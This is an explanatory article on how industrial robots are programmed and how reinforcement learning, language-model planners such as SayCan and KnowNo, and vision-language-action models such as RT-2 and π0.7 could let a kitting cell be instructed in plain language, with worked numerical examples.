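# Robots instructed in natural language: foundation models, reinforcement learning and coding agents in industrial automation

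## How industrial robots were programmed, and what changed

An industrial robot is an automatically controlled machine that handles parts or tools, moves along at least three axes and can be reprogrammed for different jobs, to paraphrase the standard definition adopted in *The State of Industrial Robotics* (Sanneman, Fourie and Shah, 2020). In a factory, it is usually a jointed arm that welds, paints, loads machines or moves parts. Companies install more than half a million industrial robots a year, according to The Robot Report, and engineers typically program each one for a single repetitive task. Since about 2022, researchers and robot companies have been trying to automate part of that engineering with machine learning. A person states a goal in ordinary language, and a trained model produces the movements or writes the program that produces them.

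### The conventional cell

A robot arm needs other equipment to do useful work, so engineers build it into a cell with a gripper or other tool, fixtures that hold the parts, sensors, guards, and a programmable logic controller (PLC). The PLC is an industrial computer that runs the machine's control logic in a repeating cycle.

To program the arm, a technician uses a teach pendant (a handheld control panel) to drive it to a position, say ten centimetres above a part, and stores that position as a waypoint. The robot program is a list of steps: go to waypoint 1 at this speed, move straight down to waypoint 2, close the gripper, wait for the gripper's sensor, go back up. The PLC starts the program once the guard door is shut and a sensor detects a part in the fixture, and it lets the conveyor move on when the robot signals that it has finished.

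Such a program closes the gripper at a point in space without referring to the part itself, so the fixture has to make sure that the part is there. Soska (2010), a robotics consultant, wrote in *Guidelines for accurate budgeting for industrial robot systems* that robots do extremely well where parts arrive in the same orientation and the process does not vary, and that a buyer whose application needs a lot of machine intelligence should consider leaving the work to people.

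When the product changes, the fixture and waypoints change too, often along with the gripper fingers and sometimes the PLC sequence and the safety arrangements. Many manufacturers hire a system integrator, a firm that designs and commissions cells, to make these changes. Sanneman and colleagues interviewed nine robot makers, research institutes and manufacturers in Germany, France and Italy, and heard that factories have to call the integrator back even for small changes to a line. A carmaker told them that scrapping all the robots from a dismantled line often costs less than reusing them. Plans can also change before the cell runs. *Enabling Digitalization in Modular Robotic Systems Integration* (2024) describes a project in which the site changed between design and installation, and the integrator found a pole in the robot's path.

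### What integration costs

Soska's rule of thumb is that the robot makes up about 25 percent of the total cost of putting it into production, so everything else costs about three times as much as the robot. In his example from an aerospace company, the total for a $100,000 robot came to $400,000. A large robot maker that is also an integrator told Sanneman and colleagues in an interview that integration costs four to five times as much as the robot. *Enabling Digitalization in Modular Robotic Systems Integration* repeats that range, qualified with "sometimes", but takes it from earlier work, so it hardly counts as a second measurement. Three times the robot's price is the safer figure for planning, and four to five times is a plausible upper range. Neither figure comes with a published sample of projects, and both predate the current wave of learned robot control.

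Programming is only part of this cost. Soska's nine budget worksheets include application software and programming support, but also tooling, fences, light curtains, foundations, compressed air, operator training, manuals and acceptance tests. Most of these costs would remain even if a machine wrote the robot program for free. More recently, Automation World's *Robotic Welding Cells* (2026) put a complete welding cell at $120,000 to over $500,000 and identified poor integration, down to the tolerances of the fixtures, as the real risk. The Robot Report, in an article that also promotes a database of integrators, says that collaborative robots, the lighter arms meant to work near people, still require an integrator because somebody has to connect the peripheral equipment and assess the risks.

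Four of the companies that Sanneman and colleagues interviewed nevertheless independently named the same next step, "programming the task and not the robot". The carmaker was more doubtful. It had tried easy-to-program arms, but they had not shortened integration because they were not robust enough for its production lines.

### A kitting cell

Kitting means collecting the parts needed for one step of assembly, usually from bulk containers, and arranging them in a tray for a worker or machine. Carmakers need it because customers configure their cars individually. Pavlichenko, Martín García and colleagues (2018) built a kitting robot and tested it with the carmaker PSA. *KittingBot*, their paper on the robot, explains that each car generates its own order for part variants, which a warehouse worker then gathers by hand. A program for kitting would have to cover these changing orders as well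 as the collecting and arranging of parts.

Take a simpler cell than theirs, with an arm that stays in one place. Around it stand containers of engine pipes, screws, and two engine supports that look almost alike. For every car the robot must lay out the correct support, a pipe and some screws in a tray. An engineer who builds this cell in the conventional way has to specify:

- the order, meaning which variants the kit needs, how many of each, from which container and into which compartment;
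- how to find the container. People put boxes down by hand and the boxes shift, so the KittingBot team fitted a model of the box's rim to edges in a colour and depth image;
- how to separate one part from the heap and where to grip it. The team needed a different rule for each kind of part: the centre and main axes of a cluster of points for the supports, the topmost cylinder for the pipes;
- how to catch a wrong variant. Here the team trained a small neural network on depth images rendered from the supports' design files, in 10,000 poses per variant, and ran the check after the robot had lifted the part clear of the others;
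- the arm's path and speed, and what it must keep away from;
- which way up each part goes into the tray, and how hard the robot may push;
- what happens when the gripper comes up empty, a part falls or a container runs out;
- the signals between robot and PLC (tray in place, kit complete, fault), and the guards and stops that protect people.

A foreman instructing an experienced worker would state the first item and perhaps the sixth. The worker supplies the rest.

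Even specialists find it hard to get robots to pick and assemble parts. *Robots Assembling Machines* (von Drigalski, Schlette and colleagues, 2019) reviews the competition at the World Robot Summit of 2018, where none of the 16 teams completely solved any of the four tasks. In the kitting task, teams had 20 minutes to fill three kits of ten parts each from bins, with screws placed head up in their holes. Most teams did relatively poorly at it, which they attributed to short development time and the different skills it required. The overall winner combined recorded waypoints with object detection based on design files, and used force control for the assembly steps.

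### Policies, and two ways to learn one

A policy is the rule that turns what a robot observes into what it does next. A list of waypoints is a very limited policy because it uses almost none of the robot's observations. The KittingBot software, which engineers wrote by hand, makes more use of them. Engineers can instead train a neural network to be the policy.

In imitation learning, people demonstrate the task, often by steering the robot remotely, while a computer records the camera images and the arm's actions at each moment. Training then adjusts a neural network until it outputs the recorded action for each recorded observation. This method doesn't require a definition of success, but the demonstrations are slow and expensive to collect.

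Reinforcement learning (RL) replaces the demonstrations with trial and error. The designer has to define states, actions and a reward, the number that tells the learning system how well it is doing. Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) did so for picking objects out of a bin in *QT-Opt*, a project from Google, its sister company X and Berkeley. Their state consists of a camera image, whether the gripper is open, and how high it is. An action is a small movement or turn of the gripper, opening or closing it, or ending the attempt. The reward is 1 if the robot holds an object above a set height at the end and 0 if it does not, less 0.05 for every step before the end, to discourage dawdling. The learner tries to maximise the discounted return, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

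G = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the first action, r₂ for the second, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and Kalashnikov and colleagues set it to 0.9 in several experiments.

Suppose an engine pipe lies against the wall of its container, and a successful grasp gives a reward of 1. Suppose also that a robot grasping at once succeeds 60% of the time (the probabilities here are invented), so its expected return is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. If it first pushes the pipe clear, it receives a reward of −0.05 for that step but then succeeds 95% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected return is −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.805. A policy that maximises return will therefore push first, despite the negative reward for pushing. The trained QT-Opt policy behaved this way without being programmed to. It separated adjacent blocks before gripping one and knocked over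 a ketchup bottle to get a better hold.

The network in QT-Opt learns a Q-function, which estimates the expected return from taking a given action in a given state. Training moves each estimate towards the reward the robot received plus γ times the estimated value of the best action in the next state. To act, the controller scores 64 random candidate actions, samples another 64 around the best six, and picks the highest-scoring of those.

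The numbers a designer chooses can have a surprisingly large effect on performance. Deducting 0.05 from the reward at each step and lowering the discount factor γ both encourage the robot to finish quickly. In one comparison using only the camera image as input, the deduction raised grasp success from 53 to 63 percent, while lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.7 cut it to 28 percent.

### From one skill to agents that write software

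QT-Opt also shows how much data and robot time it took to learn a skill in 2018. Seven arms made about 580,000 grasps in about 800 robot hours over four months. A hand-written script that succeeded in 15 to 30 percent of attempts collected the first data, and the learned policy took over once its success rate reached 50 percent. On objects not used in training, the policy succeeded in 87 percent of attempts after training on the stored grasps alone, and in 96 percent after 28,000 further grasps made while it was still learning. When the robot had to empty a bin that was not refilled, its success rate over 30 attempts was 76 percent, because the last objects were small and tended to sit in corners.

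All of this produced one skill, lifting any object, without selecting a particular one. A kitting cell would also have needed to choose the right part, orient it and place it, and with this approach each of those skills would have required its own reward and its own training.

Researchers next turned to foundation models to share learning between tasks. These are large neural networks, such as the language models behind chatbots, that are trained on broad data and then used for many tasks. Around 2022 researchers began to use language models as planners, which broke an instruction into steps and chose a skill for each step from a fixed list. Robots could then respond to a much wider range of instructions, but they gained no new movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) identifies this dependence on ready-made skills as the limit that researchers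 set out to remove in the next generation of models. The best-known early model of that generation, Google's RT-2 of 2023, was a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs the robot's movements directly.

Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026), two of whom work at Siemens, divide this development into five levels in *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*. The first is fixed trajectories, the second is programs that adjust to a sensor, and the third is solutions for one problem on one hardware setup, such as QT-Opt. The fourth is broadly pretrained models that need little tuning, which foundation models made possible, and the fifth is generalists that need only an instruction or a demonstration. The survey rated 324 foundation models against 149 criteria for industrial use, and even the best met only a fraction of them. A language model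 made most of those judgements, with expert ratings as a check, so the broad finding deserves more trust than any single score.

Companies are starting to deploy general robot models before the fifth level has been reached. In March 2026 The Indian Express reported, in *Skild AI, Nvidia deploy robot brain on Blackwell assembly lines*, that a general model from the start-up Skild AI would run robots on Foxconn's assembly lines in Houston. The companies called it an early commercial deployment. The report gives no figures on speed or failures.

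The most recent change is that coding agents can write the robot's software. A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to write, run and revise code over many steps. It can write a control program, observe the robot's attempt and correct the program if the attempt fails. *A Survey of Robot-Learning Techniques* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) finds only a few very recent systems, including ASPIRE, ENPIRE and RoboClaw (all from 2026), that combine revising code after a failed run, keeping working code for later tasks, and testing several candidate programs against one another.

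### Weights or code

Jena and colleagues organise their survey around what each system delivers for use on the robot. A VLA is delivered as weights, the numbers inside a trained network, while coding agents deliver programs. The robot may fill the same tray with either, but the way to change how it does so is different.

Suppose the kitting robot keeps gripping pipes too close to one end. If the skill is stored in a neural network's weights, an engineer collects better demonstrations or lets the robot practise, and training then changes many weights at once, including some that the robot also relies on for screws and supports. If the skill is written in code, the engineer or a coding agent rewrites the line that picks the grasp point, and a colleague can read the change. But a program can call only the perception and movement functions available to its author, and rules for untangling a heap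 of parts are hard to write, which is why people turned to learning.

A system can combine code and trained weights, so the survey oversimplifies a little when it describes them as rival approaches. KittingBot used code for its sequence and grasp rules and a trained network for its variant check, and programs that coding agents write often call trained networks to find objects. An engineer therefore chooses between code and weights for each function, and that choice determines how much to retest after a change. Changing code may require retesting only the altered lines and whatever depends on them, whereas changing weights requires, in principle, retesting every part in the tray.

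## Stating the goal in words and checking that it was met

Suppose the kitting cell already has a policy for every movement it needs, some written as code and some stored as weights. A foreman says, "Fill the tray for the next car." Software has to break that sentence into steps, work out which objects in the camera image each step refers to, and recognise when each step is finished. If the sentence could refer to more than one part, the software should ask which one he means.

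### Choosing the next step

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, an early system of this kind from Google that ran on a wheeled robot with one arm. A language model told about a spilled drink may suggest a vacuum cleaner that the robot cannot use. SayCan therefore restricts the model to a list of trained skills, each with a short label such as "pick up the apple". The model gives every label a probability of being the right next step, given the instruction and the steps so far.

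A second number is the estimated probability that the skill would succeed if the robot tried it now. It comes from a value function, similar to the Q-function in QT-Opt, trained with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Without discounting, the expected return is therefore the probability of success. SayCan connects words to objects by giving the value function the camera image as input, so "pick up the apple" scores high only when an apple is in view.

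SayCan multiplies the two numbers:

score = P(label is the right next step) × P(skill succeeds now)

The robot runs the skill with the highest score, adds its label to the text, and repeats the calculation until the label "done" wins. Take the instruction "Put a support A and a pipe in the tray", at a moment when the supports of type A lie half buried (all the numbers here are invented):

| Skill | Right next step | Succeeds now | Score |
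|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a support A | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.150 |
| Pick up a pipe | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.315 |
| Pick up a support B | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| Put the held part in the tray | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

The robot sensibly starts with the pipe. Once the pipe is in the tray, the language model might give support A 0.85 and support B 0.08. If a failed attempt has pushed the last support A into a corner, however, the robot's chance of picking it up might drop to 0.05. Support A then scores 0.043 and support B 0.072, so the robot picks up the wrong part because it is easier to reach. That substitution might be tolerable in a kitchen, but a kitting cell would need an extra rule, such as having the robot stop and call someone when it is unlikely to succeed in picking up the requested part.

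Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions. In a mock kitchen where the robot had trained, it chose a correct sequence of actions for 84 percent of the instructions and carried out 74 percent of the instructions. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81 and 60 percent. When the team removed the success estimates, correct planning in the mock kitchen fell to 67 percent, so the estimates clearly help. Everyday phrasing was hardly an obstacle, as SayCan correctly planned all 15 instructions with loosely chosen verbs ("restock the rice chips") and 93 percent of their plainer equivalents.

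SayCan did worse on long tasks, mostly because the language model chose "done" too early, for example after the robot had brought only one of two objects. In kitting, the same error would leave the kit missing a part. SayCan did not separately check the result, and if a skill failed, the next decision might not account for it.

### A reasoning model and a motion model

Newer systems use an embodied reasoning model, a vision-language model that plans the robot's steps and judges progress, and leave the movement to another component. One example is Gemini Robotics ER 2, which Google DeepMind released in July 2026. It accepts text, images, video and audio but outputs only text, according to its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026). It therefore has to call a tool to move anything. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) explains that developers declare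 the available tools in advance, and that these can include a vision-language-action model (VLA), a navigation function or any function of their own.

In the kitting cell, the work could run like this:

1. The developer declares three tools: one reads the next car's order, one passes a short instruction to the VLA, and one calls the operator.
2. The reasoning model receives "Fill the tray for the next car", reads the order and finds that the kit needs a support A, a pipe and four screws.
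3. It locates the right container in the camera image. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the technical report on an earlier generation, lists pointing and object detection among the outputs.
4. It sends the VLA an instruction such as "pick up a support from the left container", and the VLA moves the arm.
5. It follows the video while the arm works, then moves on, repeats the step or calls the operator.

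Unlike SayCan, such a system can generate a step that nobody listed beforehand. It also lacks SayCan's separate value function, so the reasoning model itself has to judge whether the VLA can carry out each step. Google DeepMind has started to test this judgment with ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark introduced in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026). The benchmark measures, among other things, whether the model can predict that a task is impossible and whether it requests human help when uncertain.

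Hansen and Xu compared ER 2 with its predecessor, ER 1.6, using a real VLA, a simulated VLA, and a person steering the robot remotely in the VLA's place. ER 2 did better in all three set-ups. The human operator is a useful control because a skilled person rarely fumbles the grasp, so the remaining failures are more likely to come from planning.

Robots controlled by a VLA often fumble. The Italian trade publication Innovation Post reports Google DeepMind's success rates for the accompanying motion model on a two-armed robot with grippers: 78.9 percent for kitting assorted tools, 74.2 percent for general picking and placing, and 89.6 percent for precise insertion. If the cell's robot did about as well, roughly one attempt in five would fail, and the cell would need a way to detect those failures.

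### Deciding that a step is finished

Google DeepMind measures this ability in two ways. In progress classification, the model assigns a video to one of five bands, from 0–20 to 80–100 percent complete. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 picks the right band 57.4 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing among five equally common bands. In moment finding, the model identifies when a key event occurs, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee. Hansen and Xu report 91.3 percent accuracy on this task and an average error of 0.96 seconds.

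Developers get both functions by asking for them in plain English. Google's developer guide, *Video understanding*, has sample prompts for finding the second at which the task was successfully completed (the answer is an empty value if it never was) and for identifying which band the final frame belongs to.

Even perfect progress classification would not be enough to release a tray that holds a ten-part kit, because nine parts is 90 percent, which falls in the same band as a full tray. Moment finding is better suited to this check, but a single accuracy figure combines two very different mistakes. Missing a completed step wastes a few seconds, while reporting a failed step as complete sends an incomplete kit to the assembly line. A manufacturer would have to measure how often the second mistake happens with its own parts.

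The timing error also limits what the model can control. An arm moving at 25 centimetres a second travels 24 centimetres in 0.96 seconds. An error of that size may be acceptable for deciding when to start on the next part, but it is much too large for stopping the arm as it presses a pipe into a holder. A force sensor wired to the robot's controller should handle that. For the finished tray, several narrow checks are probably safer than one general question about success. A scale could detect missing screws, and a trained variant check like KittingBot's could verify the two supports. The video model can then monitor for problems that have no dedicated sensor, such as a part slipping or spilling.

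### When to ask a person

The foreman has said "the engine support", but both supports are in view. *CLARA* (2026) found that vision-language models tend to overestimate how well they have understood vague commands like this one, so letting the model ask whenever it reports being unsure isn't enough. KnowNo, the system in *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), instead uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets the threshold for asking from past cases with known answers.

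KnowNo has a language model write four possible next steps, A to D, and adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each letter a probability. Before the robot goes into service, engineers collect N example situations and mark the right option in each. For every example they record

s = 1 − (the probability the model gave to the right option)

so a high s means that the model did badly. They choose a tolerated error rate ε, sort the scores from low to high, and take the score in position k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Call that score q. In service, KnowNo keeps every option whose probability is at least 1 − q. If exactly one option remains, the robot acts. Otherwise it asks.

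Suppose the engineers collect 19 examples and tolerate errors in 15 percent of cases. Then k = (19 + 1) × 0.85 = 17. If the 17th score is 0.72, the threshold is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28. For "put the engine support in the tray", the model gives support A 0.50 and support B 0.38. Both are above 0.28, so the robot asks which one to use. For "put a support A in the tray", the model gives A 0.91 and no other option is above 0.28, so the robot proceeds without asking.

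The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If the new situation comes from the same distribution as the 19 examples, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. In 17 of those places, or 85 percent, the score is no higher than q, so the right option stays on the list. The argument holds however bad the model's probabilities are, because a worse model leads to a lower threshold and more questions. When Ren and colleagues replaced Google's PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, the system still met its target but asked for help in 86 percent of cases instead of 67.

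The 85 percent is an average over all the example sets the engineers might have collected, and an unlucky set of 19 can give less. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and adjusted the threshold so that the guarantee would hold for 99 percent of such sets. Labelling 400 single-step examples took them about an hour and a half. A stricter target also needs more examples. For an error rate of 1 percent, k is larger than N when there are fewer than 99 examples, so the robot has to ask every time.

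Answering a robot's questions takes up a person's time. In 50 trials of KnowNo with an arm sorting toy food, the robot completed 74 percent of the trials against a target of 75 percent, compared with 38 percent without help. However, it asked at least one question in 92 percent of the trials. A cell that fills a tray every minute couldn't stop for questions that often, so its instructions have to be specific enough that questions are rare.

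The guarantee also assumes that the text given to the model describes the objects correctly, that the person answers correctly, and that the robot can carry out the chosen step. The old examples would no longer apply to a new support variant, so a new set would be needed. The assumption that the robot can carry out the step failed in the team's kitchen test. The plans were right 87 percent of the time, above the 85 percent target, but the robot completed only 76 percent of the tasks.

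*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops that assumption. The robot's policy proposes ten possible movements. A second network predicts what the camera would see after each one, and a vision-language model describes the predicted results. Another model chooses among the descriptions, with "none of the above" as an extra option, and conformal prediction again determines how many options to keep. If one movement is left, the robot makes it. If several options are left, it asks a question. If only "none of the above" is left, the robot asks a person to take over the controls and correct the movement, and the correction becomes training data for a small add-on network.

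On a real arm, adding calibration and questions raised success on ambiguous instructions by 15 percentage points over a similar system that never asked. In a task where the robot had to put a cup in one of two bins, people intervened for about 6 percent of each run on average, compared with 10 percent when they decided themselves when to step in. The tests were small, with 20 ambiguous and 20 clear instructions per task, and the guarantee now depends on accurate descriptions of the predicted results. Still, distinguishing an unclear instruction from a task the robot can't do matters in a factory, because the foreman can quickly clarify an instruction, while a task the robot can't do may need a technician.

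*CLUE* (2026) looks for ambiguity without listing any options. A vision-language model links the words of an instruction to regions of the image with varying strength. When several objects fit the instruction, the links spread over all of them, and a small network trained on these patterns can flag the instruction as ambiguous.

### Showing the task instead

Some tasks are easier to demonstrate than to describe. In August 2026 Skild AI presented S1, a robot model that takes a video of the task instead of a written instruction. The company trained it on recordings in which only a demonstration specified the task, often filmed in another room, from another angle or with a different body doing the work. The model therefore had to learn what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. A new video serves as a prompt and doesn't change the model's weights. In the company's plant-potting example, the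 robot started work 11 minutes after filming began.

Skild AI's *Introducing S1* compares two robot models that the company trained on the same 100,000 hours of data, with the same computing power and nearly the same design, but prompted one with videos and the other with text. On tasks missing from the training data, the video model succeeded at 66 percent of steps and the language model at 9 percent. Skild AI suggests that the language model did worse because words alone don't specify how to make a movement that was missing from its training, such as flipping a pancake, and because there may be no concise phrase for an unfamiliar sequence of familiar movements.

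The comparison isolates the effect of the prompt quite well, but Skild AI built both models and both sets of test tasks. Wessling (2026), in *Skild AI unveils S1 flagship robot foundation model*, presents the one-video ability as the company's claim. The 66 percent is an average per step, and whenever the robot failed, a person corrected the error so that the evaluators could grade the next step. If steps were independent and nobody helped, the robot would complete a ten-step kit correctly 0.66¹⁰ of the time, or less than 2 percent. S1 often retries after a mistake, so the true rate could be higher, but the published figure doesn't measure how often it finishes a whole task alone.

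On familiar tasks, with only 1,000 hours of training data, the text model outperformed the video model, 53 percent to 43. With more data, the video model led on these tasks too. Skild AI's explanation is that a sentence allows many ways of doing a task, while a video shows one. When the company trained the text model further on the unfamiliar tasks, it matched S1's single-video result after about 380 demonstrations and reached 86 percent after 2,000. Collecting 2,000 demonstrations is practical for a manufacturer that will fill the same kind of tray for three years, but a single video makes more sense for a job that changes every week.

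S1 also treats the video as a goal rather than a path to copy. When the video showed a watering can but only a cup of water was available, S1 used the cup. This substitution is useful when watering a plant, but the same flexibility could lead S1 to put support B in the tray when the container of support A is empty. A video of one kit also can't show that the choice of support depends on the order, so the foreman would still have to explain this or the software would have to look it up.

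### What "fill the tray" leaves out

KnowNo can ask which support the foreman means because both are plausible answers. It is unlikely to ask how hard the robot may press, since none of its options would mention force. Researchers have also begun to train systems to ask for missing details. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), a survey, describes one called AskToAct, which learns from deliberately incomplete requests. It presumably works best for the kinds of detail that its developers thought to remove.

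For the kitting cell, the missing details include these (the values are invented):

| Left unsaid | A fuller statement | What puts it into effect |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | One support A, one pipe and four screws for this car | Order database, read through a tool |
| Tolerance | Screws head up, support within 2 mm of its position | Drawing of the tray and a measurement |
| Force | Never press with more than 30 newtons | Force sensor and robot controller |
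| Cycle time | Every tray complete within 60 seconds | Design of the whole cell and its acceptance test |
| Damaged part | Put a part with a damaged thread in the reject box and take another | Inspection standard for "damaged", words for the rest |
| Empty container | Continue with the other parts and call the operator | Words, and a tool that makes the call |

It is becoming plausible that language will replace robot programming for setting the order of the steps, choosing among parts the cell already handles, and responding to everyday trouble such as an empty container. An engineer used to write these as branches in a program, and a reasoning model can now derive them from a paragraph of instructions.

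Stating a tolerance, force limit or cycle time in a prompt does not ensure that the robot meets it. A limit of "no more than 30 newtons" has an effect only if an engineer sets it in the controller and tests it. ER 2 has no force reading unless a tool supplies one, and its output would come too late to protect the part. Cycle time depends on the arm, the layout and the number of retries. The stops that protect people and the signals between the robot and the PLC must also be defined exactly. Google DeepMind's model card rules out safety-critical uses, where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone or damage property.

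A model can follow the instruction "put damaged parts in the reject box", but somebody has to decide how deep a scratch counts as damage, preferably with photographs of parts on either side of that limit. Once the robot cell depends on the written rule and the photographs, they are engineering documents. They need a version number, and every part needs to be tested again after each edit, as it would after a change to a network's weights.

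## Training one model to turn images and instructions into movement

When a reasoning model sends the instruction "pick up a support A", a vision-language-action model (VLA) turns it into positions for every joint of the arm, many times a second. Most current VLAs start as vision-language models, which have learned from internet data what a pipe looks like and what "left" means. Developers then train them further on recordings of robots at work.

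### From camera image to motor command

One example is π0.7, which the US start-up Physical Intelligence introduced in April 2026. It has about five billion weights. Four billion of them started as Google's vision-language model Gemma 3, and another 860 million form the "action expert", a smaller network that produces the movements. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a cycle that would look like this in the kitting cell:

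1. Up to four cameras supply images, typically one in front of the robot and one on each wrist. Recent frames, taken a second apart, show the model what has just happened.
2. An encoder turns the images into tokens, the lists of numbers that the network processes. The software adds the arm's joint positions and the instruction in similar form.
3. The vision-language part relates the words to the images. The action expert reads that part's internal activity and outputs the next 50 positions for the arm and gripper.
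4. A simple controller drives the joints towards each position in turn. If the model has given positions for the gripper instead of the joints, software first calculates the joint angles that would put the gripper there.

π0.7 shrinks every image to 448 by 448 pixels. If the front camera's picture is 90 centimetres wide, one pixel covers about 2 millimetres, which is the whole tolerance for placing a support in the tray. The wrist cameras give a closer view, but the model has no other way to measure the gap.

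### Movements as tokens

Google's RT-2 of 2023 produced movements much as a language model produces text. In this approach, engineers divide the range of each quantity into bins and give each bin a token. If the gripper can move up to 5 centimetres either way in one step, for example, 256 bins are about 0.4 millimetres wide. During training, the model receives the images and instruction from a recording and predicts the tokens of the recorded movement one by one. The loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is

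loss = −log P(recorded token, given the images, the instruction and the earlier tokens)

A model that gives the recorded bin a probability of 0.25 has a loss of 1.39 (using natural logarithms), and at 0.9 the loss falls to 0.11.

RT-2 trains on the same kind of loss as language models, so Google could combine image-and-text tasks from the internet with the 130,000 recorded episodes from which an earlier robot model, RT-1, had learned 700 tasks. Kawaharazuka and colleagues credit this joint training with RT-2's strong generalisation to new environments. OpenVLA, a later model that is openly available, closely follows RT-2's design.

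The drawback is that this is slow, because the model has to generate the tokens one after another. A robot with six joints and a gripper needs seven numbers per step, so at one token per number, 50 steps take 350 tokens.

### Movements from noise

Physical Intelligence's first model, π0, generated a whole sequence of movements at once with a method called flow matching, and its successors have kept that method. Training takes a recorded movement a, a set of random numbers ε of the same size (the noise), and a random τ between 0 and 1, and mixes them:

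x = τ·a + (1 − τ)·ε

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the recorded movement. The network receives x, τ, the images and the instruction, and outputs v, the direction in which x should change. In its standard form, the loss is the squared distance between v and the straight route from the noise to the recording, averaged over many recordings and random draws:

loss = ‖v − (a − ε)‖²

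For example, one number in a movement could be the sideways position from which the gripper approaches a pipe. If the demonstrator approached from 20 millimetres to the right (+20) and the noise is −10, then at τ = 0.25, x is 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × (−10) = −2.5, and the correct v is 20 − (−10) = 30. Moving at that rate for the remaining 0.75 of τ brings x to −2.5 + 22.5 = 20, the recorded position.

When the robot is in use, there is no recording, so the software starts with fresh noise as x and changes it in the directions the network predicts. π0.7 does this in five steps, adding a fifth of v to x each time, and the final x is the movement.

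Flow matching has an advantage over predicting the movement directly when several movements are correct. Suppose half the demonstrators approached the pipe from +20 and half from −20. A network trained to output one position with the smallest squared error would output 0, and the gripper would come down on top of the pipe. Flow matching also trains on a squared error, but the network averages only over the recordings that could have led to the current x. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 millimetres, an x of +10 at τ = 0.5 is about 3,000 times as likely to have come from a right-hand approach as from a left-hand one. The network therefore steers x to the right, and would have steered it to the left if the noise had drifted that way.

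Token prediction is still used in training. Ai and colleagues train the vision-language part of π0.7 to predict compressed movement tokens because that loss is comparatively stable. They also prevent the action expert's errors from changing the vision-language part's weights.

### Why the model predicts a short sequence

The 50 positions that π0.7 generates together are called an action chunk. A chunk lasts one second on most of the robots that Ai and colleagues used, because these take 50 commands a second. It lasts 2.5 seconds on the UR5e, an industrial arm from Universal Robots, which they ran at 20 commands a second. The robot executes the first 15 or 25 positions and then switches to a newer chunk.

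Chunks give the model time to calculate. Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 to cope with delays of up to 240 milliseconds, during which a fast robot needs twelve commands. The software calculates the next chunk while the arm executes the current one, and training with simulated delays teaches the model to continue smoothly from commands already under way. A chunk also commits the arm to one approach for a moment. A policy that chose again every 20 milliseconds might start to the left of the pipe, then to the right, and make no progress.

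Executing actions in chunks makes the robot slower to react. On the UR5e, 25 steps take 1.25 seconds, and if the heap slides during that time, the gripper closes where the pipe used to be. An engineer can have the robot execute fewer steps before switching to the next chunk, but this requires more computing and creates more joins between chunks.

### Labels, pictures and spoken coaching

People who demonstrate a task work at different speeds and make mistakes. Developers usually discard the poor recordings, because a network trained on all of them reproduces the bad habits along with the good. Ai and colleagues instead kept the poor recordings and labeled all the data. The labels give each recording's length, its quality on a scale from 1 to 5, whether the current segment contains a mistake, and whether the commands refer to joints or to the gripper. When the robot is in use, the software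 sets the labels to quality 5, no mistake, and a length shorter than that of 85 percent of the recordings. It can also calculate each sampling step with and without the labels and move further in the direction of the difference, which strengthens the labels' effect.

To test the labels, the team sorted its shirt-folding recordings by quality and speed and trained eight models on the best 30 percent, 50 percent, 80 percent or all of them, with and without labels. Adding poorer recordings could make the model worse without labels, but with labels it kept improving even as the average quality of the data fell. π0.7's full training set included runs by π*0.6, an earlier model that the company had tuned with reinforcement learning. π0.7 roughly matched the specialised versions of π*0.6 at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes. Training with labels is an attractive way to use the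 failed attempts that a kitting cell produces every day, provided that somebody labels them.

The prompt can also contain subgoal images. A second model, built on an image generator with 14 billion weights, uses the current camera images and the next instruction to draw what the cameras should show a few seconds later. For "put the support in the tray", the picture would show which way up the support should lie, which the instruction doesn't specify. The software requests new pictures whenever the instruction changes or four seconds have passed.

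These generated pictures helped most when an instruction went against the pattern in the team's recordings. The recordings showed robots moving food from a fridge to a microwave but never back, and success at the reverse task depended on the pictures.

A person can also coach the robot through an unfamiliar task by giving one short instruction at a time, such as "open the air fryer". Ai and colleagues then used the recorded instructions to train a separate planner to replace the coach. The planner did about as well as the coach in five tasks, and nobody had to steer the arm by hand. A foreman could teach a new tray sequence this way if the model already handled every movement in it.

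### Shirts on an unfamiliar arm, and a disputed air fryer

Physical Intelligence collected most of its folding data on light two-armed robots and none on its pair of UR5e arms, which are longer and much heavier. π0.7 nevertheless folded T-shirts on the UR5e with an 80 percent success rate. Ten of the company's most experienced operators, who had also never folded a shirt with the UR5e, succeeded 80.6 percent of the time. Operators of the light robots had tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table, but on the UR5e π0.7 gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits that arm better.

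The comparison is with skilled operators on their first attempts, who would presumably improve with the practice a factory would give them. The UR5e was also new only to folding, because the company had already used it to record other tasks. A manufacturer whose arm appears nowhere in the training data shouldn't expect the same result. Still, the experiment suggests that people could demonstrate kitting on a cheap, light robot and transfer much of the skill to the industrial arm.

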